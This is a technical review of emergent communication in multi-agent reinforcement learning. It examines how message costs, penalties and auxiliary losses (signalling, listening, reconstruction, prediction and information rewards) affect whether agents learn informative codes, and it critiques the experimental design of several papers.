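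### When the hidden information makes no difference

Liu (2025) reports in *AI Mother Tongue* that two agents quickly develop a communication system in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent can cooperate or defect, and the rewards depend on whether a picture shows an even or odd handwritten digit. The agents share a codebook of symbols, which a separate network learns by compressing the pictures. Agent A sends a sequence of these symbols, and agent B replies with its own sequence. The first symbol of each sequence also determines the sender's action, which is to cooperate if the symbol is in the lower half of the codebook and to defect if it is in the upper half.

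Adding the two agents' rewards in the printed reward formula gives these totals:

| Actions | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| One cooperates, the other defects | −1 + 5 = 4 | −2 + 5 = 3 |
| Both defect | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Mutual cooperation earns the most in both columns, and it is easy to learn because the training rule rewards each agent for the joint total. If the partner cooperates, cooperating raises the total from 4 to 10 in even rounds and from 3 to 8 in odd ones. If the partner defects, cooperating raises it from 0 to 4 in even rounds and from 0 to 3 in odd ones. Each agent should therefore cooperate whatever the picture shows and whatever the partner does, so the agents face no joint exploration problem. A pair that ignores all messages can earn the maximum average of 9, which means communication cannot improve on the no-channel baseline.

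Liu acknowledges that the digit never changes the best joint action, but argues that the varying rewards make the task harder to learn. The paper's text ties the rewards to the digit, while its formula ties them to whether the round number is even or odd, which would make the picture irrelevant even to the size of the reward. A later passage gives the total for mutual cooperation as 6, which does not fit the formula. According to the paper's description of agent B's network, B receives the picture and its label along with A's message, so A has no private information to send.

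After about 200 rounds, both agents settled on one sequence that means cooperate and used it for most of the remaining 10,000. A sequence that stays the same for every picture carries no information about the picture, and the reward table alone explains the high reward. Liu instead takes the sequence as evidence that the agents had compressed their meanings into an efficient code. The empty message arose without any penalty for silence, and such a penalty could never have applied because every action in this design is also a symbol.

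The paper also reports that agents trained with the signalling and listening losses of Eccles and colleagues had not reached a stable reward after more than 10,000 rounds, while agents trained without them reached one after about 9,000. Liu concludes that such aids may be unnecessary engineering. Another possible explanation is that the signalling loss pushed the agents into defecting on some pictures, when the best policy was to cooperate on all of them. The loss encourages an agent to vary its messages with what it sees, and in this design a different first symbol can mean a different action.

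A small change to the rewards would make the task a real test of communication. Suppose only A sees the digit, which decides which column applies, and when the digit is odd, mutual defection earns 8 and mutual cooperation earns 0. Without messages from A, B would do best by always cooperating, and A would cooperate on even digits and defect on odd ones. The pair would then average 6.5, compared with 9 if they had a working code.

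## How the size and timing of charges bring silence and idleness back

A charge, whether a message cost or a penalty for acting without a signal, can stop agents from learning to send useful messages even when the receiver badly needs them. Either charge can apply from the first training episode, but messages increase reward only once the sender and receiver share part of a code. Until then, the charge is often the clearest difference between an agent's options, so the agent learns to avoid whatever triggers it. With a message cost, the sender learns to stay silent. With a penalty for acting without a signal, the receiver may learn to wait or the sender to signal constantly.

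A limited literature search found no study that varies the size or timing of a penalty for silence. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* adds a message cost late in training, not a penalty for silence. The experiments below involve message costs or penalties in other kinds of task, so applying their results to penalties for unsignalled action is an inference.

A charge has no effect if every option incurs it. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* deducts 0.05 for each speaking turn, whatever the language model writes. Training compares several candidate responses and favours those that score above the group's average. If r is one candidate's score and r̄ the average, the deduction cancels:

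(r − 0.05) − (r̄ − 0.05) = r − r̄

According to the paper, the deduction therefore does not discourage speaking. A penalty for acting without signalling could cancel out in the same way. If a pair acts in silence in every episode the algorithm compares, each episode receives the same penalty, so the comparison does not favour sending a message.

### A message cost in a maze

*Over-communicate no more*, by Kalinowska and colleagues, is an early test of message penalties in a task with many steps. The receiver starts at the bottom of a maze with two junctions and has to reach a target in one of four corners, nine steps away. The sender sees the whole maze and picks one of five symbols at each step, including a null symbol that carries no penalty. Some receivers see only the symbol, while others also see the three squares ahead. The researchers tested both kinds with and without memory. Both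 agents get a reward of 1 if the receiver reaches the target within 100 steps.

The experiments probably used three fixed message penalties: 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The paper lists these three in its description of the set-up, but its results section mentions four and later three. Very few pairs learned to reach the target reliably under a fixed penalty. The senders sent few messages early in training, which probably left the agents too little practice to agree on a code. The 0.05 penalty seemed to work best.

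Each charge is small compared with the reward of 1, but the charges add up quickly when a pair fails. A sender that chooses evenly among the five symbols sends a non-null one at 80 per cent of steps. Over a failed episode of 100 steps, with later rewards discounted by 1 per cent per step as in the experiment, it loses about 0.5 at the lowest charge, 2.5 at the middle one and 5.1 at the highest. It can avoid this loss by always sending the null symbol. The agents choose at random only 1 per cent of the time, so a sender that has come to prefer the null symbol sends another at about 0.8 per cent of steps. The receiver then gets, on average, fewer than one non-null message in a full episode.

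Even a working code may bring the sender little net reward. A receiver with neither memory nor a view needs guidance at every step, and the paper gives nine messages as the minimum. With a charge of 0.1 per message, nine messages leave the sender with a discounted total of only 0.06. The pair could do better by using the null symbol for the most common move, but they would have to discover that convention too.

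More pairs found the shortest route when the receiver had memory. Their success alone is weak evidence of communication, because a receiver with memory could memorise a tour of all four corners. Even if it returned to the start after each wrong corner, the tour would take at most 63 steps, well within the limit. The tour would earn an average discounted reward of about 0.72, compared with 0.92 for going straight to the target. A perfect code is therefore worth at most 0.20 more than silence, and with a charge of 0.05 per message, a pair that sends more than four messages does worse than a silent one.

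### Charging after a code exists

To protect early exploration, Kalinowska and colleagues also tried message charges that started at 0 and rose in stages. One schedule rose by 0.01 at a time, and the other jumped from 0.01 to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A pair advanced when its success rate reached a threshold between 92 and 97 per cent, or after 15 million steps in one stage. Pairs trained this way learned as reliably as pairs that were never charged, but sent only slightly fewer messages. The gradual schedule gave the better overall results.

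The researchers observe that agents seem unlikely to change a code that works, probably because shortening a code is another joint exploration problem. If the sender replaces "go up" with the null symbol, the receiver has to learn that the null symbol now means up. Until it does, the pair saves on the message but may miss the target.

They had more success when the receiver instead had to ask for each message by standing still for a turn. Receivers that could see ahead asked about 2.06 times per episode, close to the minimum of two. Those without a view asked about 9.76 times, compared with a minimum of nine. Pairs still learned to reach the target reliably, though in some mazes they took slightly longer routes.

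Taking away a turn for each request works partly like a charge that adjusts itself to the pair's success. A pair that never reaches the target has no reward to delay, so it loses nothing by asking. Once the pair succeeds, each request delays the reward by one step and lowers its value by about 0.009, which is less than the smallest fixed charge the researchers tried. Comparing the lost turn with a fixed charge therefore doesn't separate the effect of the kind of charge from the effect of its size. The two setups also differ in who decides to communicate, since the receiver decides when the charge is a lost turn and the sender decides when it is fixed.

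Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also saw agents shut down their channel before they had learned to write meaningful messages. They penalized messages in only half of the training episodes and told the agents which kind of episode they were in, so the agents could keep communicating in the episodes without the penalty and learn what to send. In a task where one agent had to tell four others which of 20 actions earned a reward, this improved the results across two network designs and two training methods. In one combination of design and training method, the agents kept the channel open only with this method of applying the penalty.

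The size of the charge still mattered. In another task, ten agents searched a grid for a single target and succeeded if they all stood on it at once. The table gives results for a network design in which each receiver weighs incoming messages by their relevance.

| Condition | Success | Messages per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | 14% | 0 |
| Free messages | 81% | 711 |
| Message cost of 0.001 | 83% | 182 |
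| Message cost of 0.01 | 21% | 7 |

The lower penalty removed about three quarters of the messages without reducing success, while the higher one reduced success almost to the level reached without a channel. But a simpler design, which averages the incoming messages, did slightly better at the higher penalty (59 per cent) than at the lower one (50 per cent). A penalty that is safe for one kind of network may therefore not be safe for another.

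### When the team reward hides a message's value

*MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) postpones the charge until the agents have trained with free messages for 2 million steps. It then trains a network for half a million steps to estimate how much team reward the agents would lose without each message. For the last 1.5 million steps, it penalises only messages with low estimated value, while keeping the agents' estimates for their actions close to the originals.

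They compared this with agents that used all 4 million steps for ordinary training. Some of these agents had a gate that could withhold a message, and some received a direct penalty for sending messages. The tasks were Hallway, in which agents have to reach their positions at the same time, and two battles in the game StarCraft II. The table gives the share of episodes won over five seeds, with the communication rate in brackets.

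| Training | Battle, 11 agents | Battle, 3 agents | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or gate | 87% (97%) | 86% (98%) | 100% (100%) |
| Gate only | 89% (93%) | 83% (94%) | 100% (98%) |
| Penalty only | 44% (9%) | 79% (41%) | 100% (56%) |
| Penalty and gate | 67% (26%) | 83% (34%) | 100% (43%) |
| *MUTE* | 77% (6%) | 81% (23%) | 97% (2%) |

Agents with a gate but no penalty hardly used the gate. Zuo and colleagues explain that all agents share a delayed reward, so an agent can hardly tell whether withholding one message made a difference.

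A direct penalty follows from the message itself, so the sender gets a clear signal about the penalty but only a faint one about the message's value. This may explain why the penalty did the most harm in the battle with eleven agents, where each agent has the smallest share in the outcome. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, however.

The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that these alternatives either fail to reduce communication much or severely damage coordination. In Hallway and the smaller battle, the penalty cut messages by roughly half or more with little or no loss of performance. The win rate clearly fell only in the larger battle, where *MUTE* also lost 10 points compared with free messages.

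Starting the pruning earlier gave worse results in the larger battle. The win rate was 77 per cent when pruning and the preparation for it began after 2 million steps, 48 per cent after 1 million and 25 per cent after half a million. Zuo and colleagues take this to mean that agents need a stable code before pruning removes messages from it. But agents largely stop improving at the task once pruning begins, so those pruned earlier also had less practice at fighting. Runs with the same short practice and no pruning would show how much of the drop in win rate came from the missing messages.

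### Penalties that agents avoid by doing less

Agents can also respond to a penalty without getting better at the task. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) studied five agents that divide 12 jobs spread over a grid. If several agents choose the same job, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. The researchers trained agents with and without a penalty of 1 for each agent that lost a turn, using three learning methods and five seeds, and compared the two groups on the task reward alone.

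| Learning method | Reduction in conflict rate | Conflict rate with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FDQN | 22.4% | 0.076 |
| QMIX | 11.7% | 0.124 |
| IQL | 3.8% | 0.233 |

The penalty made agents collide less often over jobs, but they finished the jobs about equally well, with the task reward changing by less than 0.4 per cent for every method. No agent sent messages in this study, so it is only an analogy, but it suggests that a fall in unsignalled actions would be weak evidence that receivers had become better informed.

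The agents in this experiment could not avoid the penalty by staying idle, because the rules forced a free agent to choose a job whenever one was available. In a warehouse task with no conflict penalty, Cardei and colleagues found that a low conflict rate could mean that agents did little. One group had to cancel 0.16 per cent of its movements but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, while another had to cancel 2.27 per cent and made 2.7.

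*RLVP* (2026) reports that penalties for forbidden actions, without a reward for completing the task, made agents stop acting, and they had no success on any seed. These agents did not communicate with each other, but one of the forbidden actions was making a call before meeting its precondition, which resembles acting before anyone has sent a message.

The paper recommends that designers penalise wrong actions rather than a lack of progress, and that they keep the reward for the outcome as the main learning signal. A penalty for acting without a signal follows the first rule, but a penalty for silence alone does not. The second rule is harder to follow before the agents share a code. If a receiver can only guess, and the rewards for right and wrong guesses cancel out, the task reward gives it no reason to act, so it can learn only from the penalty.

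*RLVP* also recommends rewarding agents for fulfilling the requirement. Where the requirement is to send a message before acting, agents would earn the reward even if the message were empty.

A penalty tied to missing knowledge would close off that shortcut. In the simulated hospital of *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026), an agent that treats a patient outside its speciality pays

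1.5 × (the patient's hidden risk) × (the intensity of treatment)

An empty message does not reduce this penalty, but a message that reveals the risk helps the agent avoid it. The agent can also avoid the penalty by not treating the patient at all, though it might give up other rewards. The paper's proof that communication is necessary does not cover this case because it assumes an average treatment intensity above 0.

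### Choosing a size and a starting time

The worked game shows how large a penalty for unsignalled action has to be before waiting becomes attractive. Acting silently earns q − (1 − q)w − p, so waiting is better once

p > q − (1 − q)w

With w = 1, the threshold is 2q − 1. A receiver that is right 90 per cent of the time on its own evidence (q = 0.9) keeps acting silently until the penalty p exceeds 0.8. For a receiver that can only guess (q = 0.5), the threshold is 0, so any penalty makes waiting better than acting silently. The risk of idleness is therefore highest when the receiver most needs a message.

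An empty message is better than silent action once the penalty p exceeds c. At q = 0.9 and c = 0.05, any penalty between 0.05 and 0.8 therefore makes empty messages, but not waiting, better than silent action.

Schedules that work for message costs do not necessarily work for a penalty on unsignalled action. A message cost introduced late in training can remove surplus messages from an existing code, but a late penalty on unsignalled action teaches nothing to a pair that already signals before it acts. A pair without a code can avoid the penalty by waiting or sending empty messages, no matter when the penalty begins. Applying the penalty in only half of the episodes, as Vijay and colleagues did with message costs, might keep the receiver practising its actions. But if the agents can tell which episodes carry the penalty, they may wait in those and act silently in the rest.

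It might work better to forbid waiting at first and allow it once the receiver starts using the messages. The penalty would then keep the sender signalling while idleness is the greatest danger. This too is an inference from the worked game and still needs to be tested in an experiment.

### Why an average over seeds is not enough

Whether a pair finds a code depends partly on chance, so some pairs can communicate while others do not, even under the same charge. Suppose ten pairs play the worked game at q = ½ and average 0.285. Three of them may have a perfect code and earn 0.95 each while the other seven wait and earn nothing. Alternatively, all ten may use a poor code that gets the action right in about two thirds of rounds. The average therefore doesn't show whether most pairs need help discovering a code or improving one.

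Chauhan and Bera found such a split in their task with two robot arms, where scores clustered around two levels. Even with an engineered sender, a few failed runs lowered the average. Their plots show every seed, which makes the split visible.

An average can also mix agents with different roles. Vijay and colleagues report a task in which one agent in each pair knew which of five actions was correct and the other did not. In one condition the agents sent no messages, so the uninformed agents should have scored about 4 out of 20 by guessing. But the table lists an average of 11.97 for receivers, with a spread of 8.24. An equal mix of informed agents scoring 20 and guessers scoring 4 would have an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 8, so the reported average probably combines the two groups and is not typical of either.

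With few seeds, researchers may miss the successful runs. If a training method produces a code in one run out of five, the chance of seeing no successful run is 33 per cent with five seeds, 11 per cent with ten and below 0.4 per cent with 25. Estimates of an effect's size are also unstable when there are few seeds. The gain that Chauhan and Bera measured from starting with a trained receiver was 0.372 after 12 seeds, 0.272 after 16 and 0.295 after 25.

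With a penalty for unsignalled action, each seed's task score is not enough to distinguish some outcomes. A useful report would also give, for each seed, how often the sender signals, how often the receiver acts, and how far the score falls when the receiver gets messages from other episodes. A pair that rarely acts has become idle, and one that signals and acts but scores just as well with messages from other episodes is probably sending empty messages.

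## Training methods that reward informative messages

Agents can avoid a penalty for unsignalled action by sending any symbol. Other training methods reward a closer link between the message and the task, measured by how much the message depends on the sender's observation, changes the receiver's behaviour, or informs the receiver about the right answer. None of the experiments below uses a penalty for unsignalled action, so they show what might replace or supplement it, but not how these methods would work alongside it.

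### Signalling and listening losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. Eccles and colleagues added one loss for the sender and one for the receiver, alongside the ordinary task reward. The sender's loss is low when it uses all its symbols about equally often overall but chooses fairly predictably in any given situation. If x is everything the sender has experienced so far, the mutual information between message and experience is

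I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

where H is entropy. Maximising this directly led to poor results, so the researchers gave the second entropy a target instead:

L_signal = −λH(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)²

The weight λ sets the importance of variety, and the target is typically about half the maximum possible entropy.

The receiver's loss is low when messages change its behaviour:

L_listen = −Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|

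Here π is the receiver's policy, x′ is its experience with messages removed, and the sum runs over actions. To estimate π̄, the researchers run the receiver's network a second time with zeros in place of messages and train that output to predict what the receiver does. The training algorithm prevents the receiver from lowering L_listen by making this prediction worse.

Both losses can be low even when the agents have no useful code. Suppose the sender sees a circle or a square, either red or blue, with all four combinations equally likely. The receiver sees only the message and should take a0 for a circle and a1 for a square. It always takes a0 after m0 and a1 after m1. Entropies are in bits.

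| What the symbol depends on | Entropy overall | Entropy given the observation | Change in policy without messages | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Nothing (random symbol) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Nothing (always m0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

Mutual information, the first entropy minus the second, is 1 bit in the first two rows and 0 in the last two. The signalling loss rewards it less directly, by setting a target for the second entropy. With two symbols the target is typically half a bit, so a fully predictable sender is as far from it as a fully random one. The loss is lowest for a sender that uses both symbols equally often and usually, but not always, chooses between them based on its observation. But a sender that reports colour does as well on both losses as one that reports shape, even though it and its partner earn only the no-channel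 baseline. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most policies that do well on these losses earn little reward. The losses are meant to get the agents using the channel, so that the task reward can then improve the code.

The same example shows why the target matters. Suppose a sender that has been reporting colour starts to report shape with probability t. The average reward becomes ½ + ½t, so it rises with every step towards shape. But the message becomes partly random whenever shape and colour call for different symbols. At t = 0.01, the reward has risen by 0.005 and the mutual information has fallen by 0.04 bits. For small enough steps, the fall outweighs the gain however little weight the designer gives to information, so the sender keeps reporting colour. With a target of half a bit, the sender picks its more likely symbol only 89 per cent of the time. Small changes around that point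 barely affect the loss, so the reward can still change the code.

When adding two handwritten digits, agents without these losses never communicated. Agents found a useful code in 88 per cent of runs with the listening loss alone and in 98 per cent with the signalling loss alone. Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each agent could gain from the channel, given its partner's current policy. The sender's possible gain rose before the receiver's with the listening loss, and after it with the signalling loss. This fits the earlier account of joint exploration.

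The researchers also tried rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver, but this brought no improvement. If the receiver's policy is fixed, the sender can influence the receiver just as much with symbols unrelated to the sender's observation, so this reward gives the receiver nothing to learn from.

A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, complained that the comparison runs without the losses were poorly set up and asked whether starting with fewer digits, an easier task, would help them. The paper's appendix partly answers this by reporting that those runs didn't beat the no-channel baseline with any of the entropy bonuses tried, but that result doesn't show whether an easier start would have helped.

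In Treasure Hunt, they tested two trained pairs by overriding the channel with a constant symbol, the one most closely linked to a particular tunnel. The receiver reached that tunnel significantly faster than with normal messages, so it was using the messages' content. However, the more typical pair had one of the partial codes mentioned earlier, covering only the rightmost tunnel. Such a code can do well on both losses, which then provide little incentive to extend it.

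### Spreading out continuous messages

Villanger and Bojesen adapted the signalling loss to messages made of real numbers in *An Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2024). Each number lies between −1 and 1, and the two ends join up, so the possible messages have no edges. For every pair of messages m and m′ in a batch of training games, the loss includes

ℓ(m, m′) = max(λ₂ − λ₁d(m, m′), 0)

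where d is the distance between them. Messages closer together than λ₂/λ₁ push each other apart, and more distant ones have no effect. This discourages the sender from giving the same message in different situations. Unlike the original loss, though, it has no term for how predictable a message is given the observation. A sender that scattered its messages at random would satisfy it too.

One of their two test games is Sequence Guess. The sender knows a sequence of three letters from a three-letter alphabet, and the receiver tries to guess it over several turns, getting a message from the sender after each guess. The table gives average scores over 30 runs for three ways of training the messages, where 1 is the best possible score. The averages use the best batch from each run, so they somewhat overstate normal performance.

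| Messages | Task reward only | Signalling loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 0.693 | 0.551 | 0.782 |
| Continuous | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.897 |
| Continuous, with gradients between agents | 0.780 | 0.958 | 0.921 |

With discrete messages, the signalling loss alone did worse than the task reward alone. The sender's messages can depend on the latest guess and the turn number as well as the sequence, so the sender can satisfy the loss by reporting information the receiver already has. Villanger and Bojesen suspect that agents get stuck more easily when nothing links learning to send with learning to receive. Both explanations could be right, and either would explain why adding the task reward helps.

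In their other game, two agents negotiate over how to divide items. They can score about 0.92 without communicating, which leaves little room to show an effect. Training with both the reward and the loss raised the score to between 0.98 and 0.99.

### Reconstructing what the sender saw

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, took the task reward out of the sender's learning altogether. One network turns the agent's view o into a list of 128 numbers, φ(o). A second network compresses this list into a message, and a third tries to recover the list from the message. Training reduces the squared error

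‖φ(o) − φ̂(o)‖²

where φ̂(o) is the recovered list. The message must therefore describe what the agent sees, whatever its partners do with it. Receivers learn from the task reward in the usual way. This removes one half of the joint exploration problem, because the receiver can learn to interpret messages that are already informative.

The researchers tested this in three tasks with ten seeds each. In the first, two agents each see a photograph from one of ten classes and have to name the class of the other's photograph. In the second, two agents have to open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents search a grid for a goal, and the researchers measure how many steps they take.

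| Training | Photographs (reward) | Doors (reward) | Search (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Messages learned from reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Reward plus the losses of Eccles and colleagues | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Reconstruction | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

The table is also a useful independent test of the signalling and listening losses. They helped a great deal with the doors but hardly at all with the photographs. In the robot tasks described earlier, Chauhan and Bera got one of their lower drone scores using these losses.

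The photographs give the clearest evidence of communication, because an agent has no other way to learn its partner's class. Guessing scores about 0.1, and agents trained with reconstruction scored 0.348, far below the maximum of 1. A score near 1 on the doors is less conclusive because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a single agent can open both doors in order, or an agent can watch its partner open the first one. They found that the second agent's choices became much less random once the red door was open. Each agent sees only a 3 × 3 patch of the grid, so this suggests that the second agent reacted to messages. But the reconstruction loss may also have improved the agents' vision, because the same network processes the image for both messages and actions. Runs with the loss but no communication channel would separate the two effects.

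When Lin and colleagues used the task reward to train a message policy on top of the reconstruction network, whose messages were already informative, scores fell in the first two tasks and stayed about the same in the search task. Alternating between reconstruction and reward training did not help either. The joint exploration problem seems to have come back once the sender also learned from reward.

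Because the sender isn't trained on the reward, one shortcut remains. A short message can't describe everything, and the loss favours whatever reduces the error most. If colour took up more of φ(o) than shape did, a sender limited to one symbol would report colour, even if the task depended on shape. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents send what they observe indiscriminately and may fail where they need to be selective.

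The loss as printed also has a simpler solution. If φ(o) were the same for every view, any constant message would allow perfect reconstruction. The loss does not discourage this, although the task reward does, because the agent needs informative features to act well.

### Learning messages by prediction

Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built on the same idea. Each agent tries to predict its own observation xᵢ from the messages of all the agents, not just its own. Agent i maximises

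Jᵢ = E[log P(xᵢ | m)] − D(Q(mᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ P(mᵢ))

where m stands for all the messages together, Q is the rule by which agent i chooses its own message, and P(mᵢ) is a flat distribution that makes every symbol equally likely. The first term rewards accurate prediction. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's choice of symbol departs from the flat distribution. The agent's actions depend on the messages, but the action reward never changes how it writes them. The approach of Lin and colleagues is the special case without the second term, in which each agent reconstructs its observation from its own message alone.

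This makes it possible to train a sender that has nothing to gain from communicating. In the first experiment, the state is left or right and only one of two agents sees it. Each agent picks a side and gets 1 if it is right and −0.1 if it is wrong. The rewards are separate, so the informed agent earns 1 whether or not it helps its partner. Without communication, the uninformed agent averages 0.45, so the two agents together average 1.45. Agents that learned messages from reward did no better than agents without a channel. Agents trained by prediction came close to the maximum total of 2, which agents reached when they shared their observations directly.

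In the second experiment, one agent sees where a reward is buried in a 4 × 4 grid but never receives any reward itself. The other must walk to the right square and dig. Learning messages through prediction again gave significantly better results than learning them from reward or having no channel.

Yoshida and Taniguchi then replaced the trained agents' messages with random symbols, and in a separate test with zeros, over 100 trials. Both replacements significantly reduced performance in both tasks. The random-symbol test is the stronger one, especially here, because the flat distribution encourages the sender to use its whole vocabulary during training, so the random symbols are less likely to have been new to the receiver.

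The objective can still score an empty message as highly as an informative one. Suppose there are two equally likely states and two symbols. A sender that reports the state perfectly makes its observation 1 bit easier to predict, but its choice of symbol also departs from the flat distribution by 1 bit. The two terms cancel, so J is the same as for a sender that chooses symbols at random. This holds if the predictor treats the observation as a whole. In the first experiment, the informed agent observes a pair of numbers, (1, 0) or (0, 1). Without a message, a predictor that handles the two numbers separately is missing 1 bit about each, so a perfect report makes them 2 bits easier to predict in total, while the departure from the flat distribution is still 1 bit. An effect like this probably favored informative messages in the experiments, but the formula does not guarantee it in every task.

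In a further test, both agents received a reward only when both chose correctly. Learning messages from reward then also worked, but it was slower and reached a lower final score than learning them by prediction. The advantage of learning by prediction was therefore largest when the sender's reward did not depend on the receiver's choice.

### Rewarding language models for useful information

The methods described so far reward messages for depending on an observation, whether or not the receiver needs to know about it. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, from October 2026, rewards messages for what they add to the other agents' knowledge. Its agents are language models that already share a language, so they don't need to invent a code. The training task allows the value of each piece of information to be calculated.

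Two to four agents have to choose the best of four options. A table rates every option on five attributes as −1, 0 or +1, and the best option has the highest total. Each agent sees part of the table. From what an agent has seen and heard, the training program works out the probability that each option is best, by considering every complete table that fits. It then adds up how surprising the correct option y* would be to each agent:

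Φ = −Σ log₂ P(y* | Kᵢ)

where Kᵢ is what agent i knows. A statement earns credit for lowering Φ. If it raises the probability of the correct option from ¼ to ½ for each of two listeners, it is worth 2 bits. The program multiplies this by 0.7, because ordinary messages fail to reach a listener 30 per cent of the time, and subtracts 0.01 for each statement.

A separate program extracts each rating from the text, and the training program compares it with the speaker's own part of the table and the reports the speaker has received. A rating earns positive credit only if it is true and the speaker had grounds for it, so a lucky guess earns none. An invented rating loses a further 0.04. True ratings can temporarily point listeners towards the wrong option, for example when the best option has one poor rating, so the penalty for a statement the speaker had grounds for is never more than 0.01.

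A request earns credit according to how much a truthful answer would lower Φ, up to 2 bits. The program reduces this credit if the requester has already heard a rating for that entry, and also if the teammate may not get another turn to speak. Repeating a request that is still waiting for an answer earns no credit. The program penalizes an agent 0.10 for requesting a rating that it already has or that no teammate can supply, and 0.10 for taking its turn without answering a request it could have answered.

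The second penalty comes closest to punishing silence, but it depends on whether another agent needs the information. An agent can avoid it by inventing an answer, because any report about the requested entry counts as a reply. But an invented answer carries a penalty of at least 0.05, while the penalty for a true answer is never more than 0.01, so giving the information is the better way for the agent to avoid the second penalty.

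The table shows the reward for each of five messages when hearing the true rating would move each of two listeners from ¼ to ½. A penalty for acting without signalling would treat all five the same, since each is a message.

| Message | Credit or charge |
|---|---|
| True rating that the listeners lack | 1.39 |
| Rating that everyone already knows | −0.01 |
| Invented rating that happens to help | −0.05 |
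| Remark without a rating or request | 0 |
| The same remark when the speaker owes an answer | −0.10 |

Agents also receive rewards for listening. Before each turn and at the end, an agent privately chooses an option and adds up the ratings it knows. Its reward is the probability that this option is best, given what it has seen and heard, plus the share of totals it gets right. An agent that ignored its teammates' reports would usually get some totals wrong.

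The researchers trained three models and tested them on seven other collaboration tasks. For comparison, they trained the same models in the same environment with a reward only for the team's final result. Dividing the paper's total scores by seven gives these averages:

| Model | Before training | Final result only | Information rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
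| Gemma-3-4B-it | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

Adding the information rewards improved results by about 3 to 3.5 points over rewarding the final result alone, a modest gain but consistent across the three models. The comparison changes more than one thing at once, because the information rewards also score individual parts of a response separately, while the final result gives one score for a whole discussion. It also does not isolate the effect of the two 0.10 penalties, so their contribution is unknown.

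Training also changed the models' behaviour somewhat. In a task where each agent holds private facts, Qwen3-8B disclosed 74.3 per cent of them, up from 68.5 per cent. Another language model judged conversations from three tasks, pooled over all three trained models. In its assessment, agents ignored their teammates' input in 22.8 per cent of conversations, down from 26.3 per cent, and went ahead without needed clarification in 32.0 per cent, down from 36.4 per cent. This last behaviour is the nearest equivalent to unsignalled action, and most of it remained. The judging model also rated agents as withholding information about as often as before (18.7 per cent, compared with 18.5), which seems inconsistent with the rise in disclosure.

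The credit for requests still allows a shortcut. An agent earns this credit when it asks, even if it gets no answer or never uses the answer, so it could collect credit by asking for a new useful rating on every turn. The reward for private answers gives it a separate reason to use what it hears, but does not remove the credit for a pointless question. Credit for statements has a similar gap, because the program calculates what an ideal listener would learn, not what the listening model actually learns.

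### When the receiver already knows

These methods differ from each other and from a penalty when the receiver has side information. In the worked game, the receiver picks the right action with probability q without using the message. Suppose it also knows how reliable its own evidence is. A perfect report of the state then lowers its surprise by an average of 1 bit at q = ½, 0.47 bits at q = 0.9, and 0 bits at q = 1. A reward based on this reduction therefore shrinks as messages become unnecessary. If each statement also slightly lowers the sender's reward, the sender does best to stay silent when messages are unnecessary.

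The signalling loss and the reconstruction loss depend on what the sender sees, so they reward the same report equally at every q. A penalty for unsignalled action also does not weaken as q changes.

The weakness of the surprise-based reward is that the training program needs the correct answer and a record of what each agent has seen and heard. These are easy to supply in the rating task, where every fact is an entry in a table. In the robot task with two arms, the designer would have to estimate what the receiver could infer from feeling the bar. If the designer underestimated this, the program would reward messages about things the receiver could already infer. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* likewise notes that open-ended tasks would need some other way to value information.

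### Does a built-in reward spoil the experiment?

Many researchers study emergent communication to learn whether a shared task is enough to produce a code. Experiments that reward communication directly are less informative about this question. If training rewards positive signalling, meaning messages that depend on the sender's observation, then finding such messages afterwards mainly confirms that the training worked and isn't independent evidence that communication emerged. Lin and colleagues describe their agents as intrinsically optimised for positive signalling.

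The usual reply is that these losses leave the meanings of the symbols free. In the digit task, there are about 670 billion ways to give each of ten digits its own symbol out of 20, and all of them do equally well on the signalling loss. The agents still have to settle on one. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about reconstruction, under which agents need not even use the same symbols for the same things. (Agents that use different codes may then fail with new partners, as in the study of successful misunderstandings.)

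This reply works better for some methods than for others. The losses of Eccles and colleagues don't specify which symbols the agents use or what they communicate about. In Treasure Hunt, the sender could have satisfied its loss by reporting its own position, but its symbols tracked the treasure's location, so the task reward probably shaped what the agents communicated about. Reconstruction and prediction require messages to be about the sender's observation, and leave the agents to choose only the symbols. The language models start with a shared vocabulary, so their results can't show how meanings arise.

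Yoshida and Taniguchi offer a different defence. They argue that human communication may itself rest on an innate tendency to help others, in which case a realistic model would include a built-in push towards sharing information. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they assume it in their experiments and do not test it.

The objection is strongest against the claim that a shared reward alone produces communication, since all of these methods add something to that reward. It matters much less to an engineer who only needs the receiver to be well informed. A researcher who wants to use the losses and still study emergence could train some pairs with the losses but no shared reward, to see which features of the code appear without that reward. Removing the losses once a code exists would show whether the task reward is enough to maintain it.
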